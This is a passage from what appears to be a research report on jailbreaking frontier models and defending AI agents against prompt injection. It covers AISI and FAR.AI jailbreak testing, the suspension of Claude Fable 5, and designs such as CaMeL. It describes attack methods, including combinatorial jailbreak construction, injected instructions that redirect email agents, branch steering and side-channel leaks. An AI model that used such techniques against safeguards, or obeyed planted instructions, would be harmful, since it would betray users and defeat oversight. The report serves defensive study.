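By late October 2026, AISI had not published a second trends report, so nobody can extend the 2025 comparison directly. Results published since then mostly concern cybersecurity. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks that take the model many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final repair worked because the deployed version had a configuration problem.

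AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and between rounds OpenAI changed the system in response to the jailbreaks AISI reported. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and they didn't appear to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before the launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

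None of these times exceeds the seven hours AISI reported for biology in 2025. They may still represent progress in cybersecurity, since one model took only about 10 minutes to break outside biology that year. Unlike a real attacker, the testers of GPT-5.6 could also read the exact policy the safeguards enforced and the monitoring model's reasoning, and they saw how the classifiers labelled each attempt. A criminal without this access would probably need longer, but nobody has published a measurement of how much longer. The access does less to explain the repeated success, because each set of patches left enough of the weakness for experts to find another way around the safeguards.

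OpenAI also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million. The best jailbreak it found barely reduced the model's abilities. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the original safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10.0% of the tasks, and after OpenAI's repairs, none. The repairs clearly stopped this jailbreak, but AISI's results show that the system still had universal jailbreaks. Attackers are automating too, and in February 2026 AISI announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

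Claude Fable 5 may be an exception to AISI's record of breaking every system it tests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that AISI, the US government, private testers and the company's own teams attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the June launch. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defines here as a method that unblocks a wide range of cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those hours were AISI's or how much inside information the testers had. The company still expects someone to find one eventually.

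### A common test for four companies

In July 2026 FAR.AI tested several companies' models against the same attacks for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. The attacks are built from 67 components: 23 ways of presenting the harmful request, 21 additions such as an invented persona, 17 ways of transforming the text or turning it into an image, and six follow-up messages. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

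Most of the building blocks came from published papers, code repositories and online forums. FAR.AI usually rewrote them because it expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known attacks. A model that had learned to block only the published versions would therefore do badly against the rewritten ones.

FAR.AI assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 from building blocks that tend to work in practice. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. FAR.AI first tested each combination on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, it went on to 24 more, and if it succeeded on half of those, to the full set of 72. FAR.AI called a combination universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least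 one domain.

Automated graders judged the answers. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 of them by hand and found that the graders had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks and counted about 2% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. The jailbreak totals are therefore probably too low.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average spent per jailbreak found at random |
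|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with about 6% of the random ones. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. The expert found no new kinds of weakness and did best largely in the domains where random attacks had already done best, which suggests that skill mainly made the same attacks more reliable.

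Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, which agrees with AISI's finding that companies protect biology best. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates one result when it says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that worked in at least one domain, and none worked in biology.

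FAR.AI credits the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic had used its classifiers since May 2025, and OpenAI had used several layers since July 2025. FAR.AI says earlier versions of both companies' safeguards were much weaker. This is good evidence that repeated testing and repair can make a system resistant to cheap attacks.

These companies' published defences are also the basis for FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under it, no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks should reliably get a model to give practical help with the five kinds of harm. FAR.AI stresses that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed it, which means they were vulnerable to attacks that rival companies already know how to stop.

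Attackers seem to be outpacing the patches for these two models for now, since someone can find a universal jailbreak for less than the price of a good dinner for four. But this isn't because defences are impossible to build.

### Estimating a price when the search finds nothing

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on queries by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so the random searches cost about $3,700 in total for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and the first is harder to find if all 63 are versions of one idea than if they are unrelated.

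FAR.AI therefore also estimated the cost for a single careful attacker, who tries combinations in random order. The attacker tests each one on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. Survivors face a test on 103 requests, enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. The attacker stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is

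cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the share of combinations that pass the test on eight requests. N is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is how many of them should pass both tests. R corrects for near-duplicates, and it equals 1 if the successful combinations are all different and rises as they become more alike.

Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, a tenth of the combinations survive the short test, one in 50 passes both tests, and R is 2. The attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination on average, which costs 35 cents. Finding a combination that passes both tests takes 50 tries on average and costs $17.50, which the correction for near-duplicates doubles to $35. An attacker who skipped the short test would make 103 attempts on every combination and spend $206. FAR.AI's estimates for chemical weapons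 on Grok 4.5 show a similar saving: $102 for an attacker who uses the short test and $719 for one who skips it.

If no combination passes, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then replaces W with about 3, using a standard statistical argument. If each random combination has a probability p of being universal, the chance that 1,000 independent tries all fail is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−1000p)

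If a fraction p of combinations are universal, the chance that 1,000 random tries all fail drops to 5% when 1000p is about 3. So 1,000 failures give 95% confidence that no more than about three combinations in 1,000 are universal. An attacker would then need at least 333 tries on average to find one, and FAR.AI puts the lower bound on the cost at about $14,200.

The bound applies to the average attacker, so some would pay less. If exactly three combinations in 1,000 were universal, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100 tries. The bound is also of little use for comparing the strongest models, because FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for every case in which it found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tried, so a search ten times as large that still found nothing would raise it roughly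 tenfold. A well-funded group could easily afford $14,200, so the bound is reassuring mainly about people with little money or skill.

### A patch for one subject

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June and its successor, Grok 4.5, two weeks later. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose. Random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

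The change in biology is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two versions had been equally weak and the 10 jailbreaks independent, all 10 would have been on the older model only about one time in 1,000. But the expert reused many building blocks, so the 10 may exploit only one or two separate weaknesses. FAR.AI also doesn't know what SpaceXAI changed, or whether it meant to fix biology in particular.

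If this was a patch, it worked well for biology and hardly at all for other subjects. The same expert combinations kept working for chemical weapons, explosives and cyberattacks, so the change probably taught the system to recognise dangerous biology rather than the attacker's tricks. A classifier that detects only biological content would produce this result. A developer that patches this way has to repeat the work for each kind of harm, but also gets some protection against tricks nobody has tried yet, as long as the subject remains recognisable.

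### What the leaderboard leaves out

FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. It acknowledges that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore good at identifying weak safeguards but is a much poorer measure of how strong the best ones are.

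FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI's experts had already found them for both, usually within hours. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI patched AISI's reported jailbreaks before FAR.AI ran its tests, and AISI's testers had inside information and could adapt their attacks. But AISI expected similar jailbreaks to remain in GPT-5.6, so FAR.AI's result should not be read as an estimate of how many there are.

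Each of FAR.AI's tests also consisted of one message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up. OpenAI says serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, so some of the cyber jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini might fail in a long operation. FAR.AI didn't check whether the dangerous answers were accurate, either.

The July results are already dated because the first edition of FAR.AI's leaderboard came too early to include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. FAR.AI plans to update it as companies release new models. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer exchanges. OpenAI bases this claim on its own tests and on its programme of internal and external jailbreak testing.

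Even if all the leading companies reached this level, the protection would be temporary. AISI points out that the cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so dangerous abilities spread to developers with weaker safeguards or none. It cites outside estimates that openly downloadable models were four to eight months behind the leaders in late 2025. Strong safeguards on the most capable models create what AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and others can prepare. To provide that time, safeguards must hold from the day a model is released, though they don't have to hold forever.

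### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The fullest public record of a single patch concerns Fable 5. In the month before releasing the model on 9 June 2026, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Within three days of the release, the US government had learned of the Amazon researchers' report that they had bypassed them. Anthropic said on 12 June that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

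The government's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with looser safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

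Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence to it only verbally. Anthropic later reported that three less capable models, including one from a Chinese company, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. The bypass would have scored close to zero on the company's draft severity scale, which starts from what a jailbreak adds to existing tools.

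The German broadcaster DW reports that the government's reason was potential vulnerabilities that could allow misuse of the technology. Officials might reasonably have worried that if researchers could bypass the safeguards within three days of release, even harmlessly, others might soon find a more dangerous way. But a narrow bypass is weak evidence that someone could soon find a broad one, and Anthropic warned that recalling models on this basis would essentially stop all new releases, because every company's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks.

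The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". The letter mentioned no change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the department had reassessed the risk that either model would be diverted and had withdrawn the controls (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

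Anthropic describes the solution mainly in terms of the classifier it trained to block the reported technique. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. According to Cyber Security News (2026), however, the department's letter based the decision to lift the controls on Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, agree release procedures with the government, and disclose any malicious use. The department kept the right to bring the controls back.

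The suspension is a poor measure of how fast Anthropic can patch, because the eighteen days between the order and its withdrawal included negotiations as well as engineering, and Anthropic hasn't said how long the classifier took to build. It also hasn't published a test of the classifier against variants of the Amazon technique. The episode does show that friendly researchers can find a weakness almost immediately, and that the response can do far more harm than the weakness. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost access.

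Fast repair also depends on keeping customer data. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this policy has real drawbacks for its relationships with customers. A company that deleted conversations immediately would protect its users' privacy better but would have less material for finding and studying attacks.

### When an old jailbreak still works

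By contrast, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, was vulnerable to a jailbreak already published for its predecessor, so attackers didn't have to find a new one. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of the model to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

Developers usually guard against this kind of failure with regression testing, which means repeating old attacks on each new version. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, using jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing. Repeating old attacks takes less work than searching for new ones, and it shows when later training has undone a fix. The developer of an open-weight model has to do this testing before release, because it can't patch the model afterwards.

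### Reporting and repair

People who find a flaw in ordinary software normally tell the manufacturer privately, allow some time for a repair, and then publish the details so that customers and other researchers can learn from them. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this procedure could work for AI safeguards. It fits jailbreaks awkwardly because one technique may work on several companies' models, and a fix usually makes the technique less likely to succeed but doesn't block it completely. Publishing the details can therefore help attackers even after a fix.

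FAR.AI sent its full results to the companies before publication and left the working details out of the public version. Governments, developers and established researchers can ask for the omitted details. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI has a rapid response team for jailbreaks found after launch.

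Companies often attach conditions to this cooperation. OpenAI, for example, put all prompts, answers and findings from its 2025 bounty for biology jailbreaks under a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy keeps malicious users from learning attacks that work, but it also prevents testers from telling the public that a company has not fixed a reported jailbreak.

A shared severity scale would make it easier to judge whether a company acted quickly enough on a report, but Anthropic's draft includes few commitments about speed. The company commits to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately once it confirms that a jailbreak is of the highest severity, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. The draft sets no deadline for completing a repair and gives no response times for less serious jailbreaks.

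Developers don't publish regular figures on how long repairs take, so outsiders can't tell whether patching is getting faster. The few dates available give only upper limits on repair times. Four private organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June, and OpenAI says it had fixed everything they found by the launch about five weeks later. But it doesn't say how many jailbreaks they reported, how long each took to fix, or whether the same testers tried to get round the repairs.

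This gap may matter because the longer a repair takes, the more new jailbreaks it has to block. The Fable 5 suspension covered 12 working days after the order arrived. Working eight-hour days, an expert who needed seven hours per jailbreak, as in AISI's test of the later system, could find roughly 13 in that time. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different systems and the suspension wasn't all spent on the patch. But if a repair did take that long, it would have to block about 13 jailbreaks to keep pace with one expert, while a repair that took a day would have to block only one.

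## Designing AI agents so that a deceived model can do little harm

The speed of repairs matters less if an attacker who fools the model gains almost nothing by it. Supporters of security by design have made the most progress towards this with agents, which are language models that use software tools to do things for a person, such as answering email, editing files or making payments. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, any of which may contain a prompt injection. Supporters assume that some injections will fool the model, so they rely on ordinary code around it to limit the harm.

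### One model to plan and another to read

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, proposed an early version in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). It divides the work between two models. The privileged model takes instructions from the user and can use tools, but never reads outside material. The quarantined model reads outside material but has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller carries out actions and passes results around.

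Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the text under a name such as VAR1. The quarantined model summarises VAR1, the controller stores the summary as VAR2, and the privileged model sends a command to display VAR2. The privileged model, which has the tools, handles only these names, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches it. The controller may pass content to the privileged model only if ordinary code can verify it, for instance by checking that it is one of a fixed list of categories.

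Willison called this solution "pretty bad" at the time. It is complicated to build, makes the assistant less pleasant to use, and fails if a programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. The design also has a gap that Willison missed, because it protects the choice of actions but an injection can still falsify the values those actions use.

### Tracking where each value came from

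Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) described this gap and proposed a system called CaMeL to close it. Five of the paper's ten authors later helped Nasr break the 12 published defences.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through the paper's main example. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

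1. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the user's files. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. When it fetches the notes, it attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where the text came from and who may read it.
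3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a name and an address. The interpreter gives both of them the notes' tags, because they derive from the notes.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that inspect the call and its arguments, then allow or deny it and give a reason.

Suppose someone has slipped a sentence into the notes telling any AI that reads them to give a different address for Bob. The quarantined model follows the instruction and returns the attacker's address. Under Willison's original design, the document would go to the attacker, because the plan sends it to whatever address the model returns. CaMeL's email policy requires a trusted recipient. This address came from the notes and isn't among those the user trusts, so the interpreter stops the call and asks the user to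 approve it.

The policy doesn't depend on detecting the malicious sentence, so rewording the sentence doesn't help the attacker. The policy is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by complete mediation, although it covers the agent's actions and not the model's knowledge. But the check would also interrupt an honest request if Bob's real address were new to the system.

An attacker can still influence material that the policy allows through. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email the day's schedule to their boss. A malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient, because the user named the boss in the request, but it can change what the email says.

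### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Across these settings, the agent has 97 harmless tasks. Each setting also has several attackers' goals, which the tester hides as instructions in the emails, files or web pages the agent will read. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting produces 629 attacked cases. The bank, for example, has 16 tasks and nine goals, which make 144 cases. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated inboxes and accounts to decide whether the agent finished its task and whether the attacker succeeded, because a language model acting as judge might also fall for the hidden instructions.

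An early version of CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025). Other groups have since run it with newer models. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran the bank tasks three times each with CaMeL's policy checks off and then on. Some of the attacked runs didn't finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

| Model | Policy checks | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
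|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

Fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly every attack, even without policies. In 97 of 144 attacked cases, the attacker needed an action that the plan for the user's task would never contain. For instance, an injected order to transfer money fails if the user only wanted a summary of recent transactions. Policies matter in the other 47 cases, where the plan already includes an action the attacker can use. With policies on, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only a little over half as many tasks.

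Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own system, and 16 tasks are a small sample, but other rivals report similar losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. In the CaMeL runs reported in *MetaPermit* (2026), the agent often retrieved the right bill or email and then stopped without answering or acting. An agent that abandons its user's task is also likely to abandon the attacker's, so some of CaMeL's apparent security in those runs came from the agent's failure to finish tasks.

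These runs may understate what a carefully configured CaMeL can do. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before any output exists, so it needs a description of the output format, which AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave out. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, added the missing descriptions and tested five models with the policies off. On a separate set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Since CaMeL relies on the model's planning and programming, the loss will probably keep shrinking as models improve.

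Stronger models also resist more injections on their own. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to teams of agents, with 949 attacked cases for each model. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. With CaMeL in every agent, the highest success rate was 0.5%.

GPT-5.5 earned its perfect score against static attacks, so the score doesn't show that developers can do without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large test in which adaptive attacks broke every leading model covered. The better argument for CaMeL rests on its design rather than on a benchmark. An attacker who rewords an injection ten thousand times may eventually fool the quarantined model, but still can't add an action to a plan that another model has already written.

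CaMeL also uses more computation. With GPT-4o, it needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). At the same token prices, a task that cost 10 cents would cost about 28 cents. A developer could reduce this cost by using a smaller, cheaper model to do the reading.

A newer system suggests that strict checks need not make an agent much less useful. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents write their actions as programs in Scala, a language whose compiler can track which parts of a program have access to files or the network. Secret data arrives in a wrapper, and the compiler rejects any program that could leak the contents. On simulated customer-service tasks, these agents scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than agents using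 tools normally, but they did slightly worse on a set of real software bugs. The system guarantees less than CaMeL in one respect, because an injection can still change which permitted actions the agent takes.

### Simpler designs for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they look for more limited agents that are still useful. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six design patterns that follow this principle to different degrees, including code-then-execute, for which CaMeL is their example.

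| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
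| Dual model | A model without tools reads, and the planner handles its answers only by name | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a full program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the content that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

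A customer-service agent that only chooses between retrieving an order link and opening the password settings can use the first pattern, without an interpreter or policies. A personal assistant that must read email and act on it needs one of the more complicated designs.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply than any of these. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised by a person or through another reliable check.

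Suppose a spam message tells an email agent to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. The attack fails if the agent reads only messages from trusted senders, or if it has no access to the real inbox. It also fails if the agent can write only to trusted recipients or needs a person to approve each draft. Meta offers the rule as a temporary measure until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

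A developer can check compliance with the rule from a list of the agent's permissions, without tracking any data. But the rule applies to the whole session, so once an agent with access to private files has read a stranger's email, every message it sends is suspect, including one to a new address the user has just typed. CaMeL could let that message through, because it records that the address came from the user.

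### Teaching the model to separate instructions from data

Other researchers try to put the boundary inside the model. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, a training method from 2024, ranks the developer's instructions first, the user's second, and text from tools and web pages last. The training examples include conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to respond as if the lower-ranking instruction were absent.

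A second method encodes data differently from instructions. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and the word "delete" normally gets the same numbers whether it comes from the user or from a stranger's email. With separate encoding, software outside the model alters the numbers for every token of data, for instance by applying a fixed rotation. An attacker can imitate a written label such as "end of document" but can't change this encoding. The model still has to learn from examples to read but never obey data encoded this way, and it may learn this imperfectly.

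Both methods take few resources to run, need no policies, and let the agent change its plan in response to what it reads. But they depend on learned behaviour, which, as Peters-Gill and colleagues note, gives no hard guarantee. When Nasr and colleagues attacked trained defences, they succeeded almost every time.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre sided with the system designers in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of its technical directors, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model takes in both as one stream, so training it to rank instructions, or marking the data for it, only adds a distinction that the model doesn't inherently make. Prompt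 injection may therefore never have a complete fix.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable", after the confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. David C advises developers to put safeguards in ordinary code first. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, so an agent reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the stranger could. Developers should also log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

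GPT-5.5's results suggest that a trained boundary can become quite strong, and the argument doesn't rule this out. But a bank would still want to limit the damage when the boundary fails, and the two kinds of defence work well together.

### Who writes the policies and who approves the exceptions

CaMeL's protection depends on people writing good policies. A large company may have hundreds of tools, and Tallam and Miller expect the policies to become inconsistent and repetitive, with nobody reviewing them as a whole. Each policy also checks one call at a time, as *CaMeLoT* points out, so requiring a backup before any deletion is awkward. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that individually permitted data transfers can combine into one that nobody intended.

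When a policy can't settle a case, the system can ask the user. But people who get many such questions soon approve everything, and even experts make mistakes. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. In Garby and colleagues' bank test with GPT-5.2, the agent completed 14 fewer of its 48 runs with the policies switched on. If the system had asked the user in each of those 14 cases instead of failing, the user would have had to make a security decision in about three runs out of ten.

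Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. The agent could read public or openly shared data after a basic check, would need a quick confirmation to change the user's files based on untrusted data, and would face full checks before sending email or money. The agent would ask the user fewer questions, but Tallam and Miller didn't test this on CaMeL. It also helps little when an agent works overnight with nobody to answer, a case that Meta admits is hard to fit into its rule.

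### Leaks around the checks

A policy can act only on the tags it receives, and the tagging sometimes misses a leak. Garby and colleagues found an example in CaMeL's interpreter, which tags a variable as secret only when the program changes it under a secret condition. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the removal, so the mark stays public although it reveals something about the balance. An attacker who can't influence the plan could exploit this only if the plan already contained such a step.

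The second leak comes from code outside the interpreter that restarts a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked a run can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about a secret. One answer is usually harmless, but 14 answers can distinguish 16,384 (2¹⁴) possibilities, enough to identify a four-digit PIN. Tallam and Miller describe other side channels. For example, if a program requests a web page as many times as some secret number, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

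Tags can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three CaMeL agents. One searched a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a coordinator directed both. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

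The coordinator handled the database's contents as untrusted, but then inserted the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent. That agent treated everything in those instructions as its user's request, so its planning model read the injection and added the email to its plan. No policies were configured, so nothing stopped the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any such hierarchy has this weakness if it reads untrusted data and its agents can freely pass results along. To remedy this, they send instructions and data through separate channels and have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. After this change, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models. The change lowered the completion rate on the professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

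### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

Some ordinary requests require the agent to trust what it reads. A user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file wants the amount and account number to come from that file, but a strict policy blocks payments based on untrusted data. Garby and colleagues' agent can declare, before it reads anything, that it will accept values from that file for that purpose. Allowing this raised completed runs from 30 to 36 out of 48 with one model and from 26 to 31 with another.

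Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on this agent succeeded. In both, the attacker had replaced the contents of the file with a fake bill. Tracking the origin of data can't prevent this, because the real bill and the fake one come from the same file.

A request to read a file and do whatever it says is harder still, because the agent can't know which actions it will need before reading the file. In Garby and colleagues' runs without policies, CaMeL's planning model sometimes handled this by writing a program that could run whichever tool the file named, so anyone who controlled the file could also control the tools.

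Agents that operate a computer through its screen face this problem constantly, because the next click depends on what has just appeared. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out every likely branch before the agent looked at the screen. These plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo.

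Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected system solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts, using 1.88 times as many tokens. Reaching 62 in practice would require someone to pick out the successful attempt. Foerster and colleagues' version of FIDES, a related design from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), consults the planner again at every step. It solved about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

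Longer plans also give attackers more branches to exploit. Many plans include a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked through to a site of the attacker's choice. In this attack, which they call branch steering, the attacker can't add an action to the plan but can influence which of the planned actions the agent takes. Policies do little to prevent this, because the coordinates of a click don't show what the click will do. Checking the screen against the page's underlying code caught some fake notices but missed others.

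### What developers deployed in 2026

Public accounts of deployed agents mostly describe simpler protections than CaMeL. The security company Sophos reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can run each session's tools in a separate container, which limits the files and processes the tools can reach. Users have to turn this on, and according to OpenClaw's documentation it is "not a perfect security boundary". A separate tool, nono, has the operating system enforce a list of what an agent can access, which the model can't override. Its makers designed it for agents on a developer's own machine.

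These measures limit damage to the computer but don't track data. If an agent may read a file and may also send email, a container won't stop it from emailing the file to an attacker. Odersky and colleagues note that coding assistants such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot often get access to a whole project folder, which may contain passwords and access keys. They cite researchers who extracted users' data through one of Anthropic's services, and others who tampered with a software project's settings to make an agent run commands silently.

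### A user who wants harmful text

None of these designs stops a user who wants the model to write something dangerous. CaMeL protects the user from third parties, so it treats the user's request as trustworthy. If the user asks how to make a weapon, the answer itself is harmful, and producing it involves no third-party data and may not require any tools. The only defenses are then refusals and safeguard classifiers, as in an ordinary chatbot.

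The designs do help against a hostile user who wants the agent to take an action or reveal someone else's data. Odersky and colleagues gave two models 11 requests to reveal secret files, some from users posing as system administrators. One model, MiniMax M2.5, revealed secrets in eight of the 11 cases when only its training protected the files, and in none when the compiler enforced the restriction. The compiler could protect the secrets because they were in files, where code could control access, and not in the model's weights.

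## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model or out of reach

When the answer itself is harmful, restricting the model's tools doesn't help. A secure design has to limit the dangerous knowledge the model contains, or limit who can use a model that contains it. Both approaches apply Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege.

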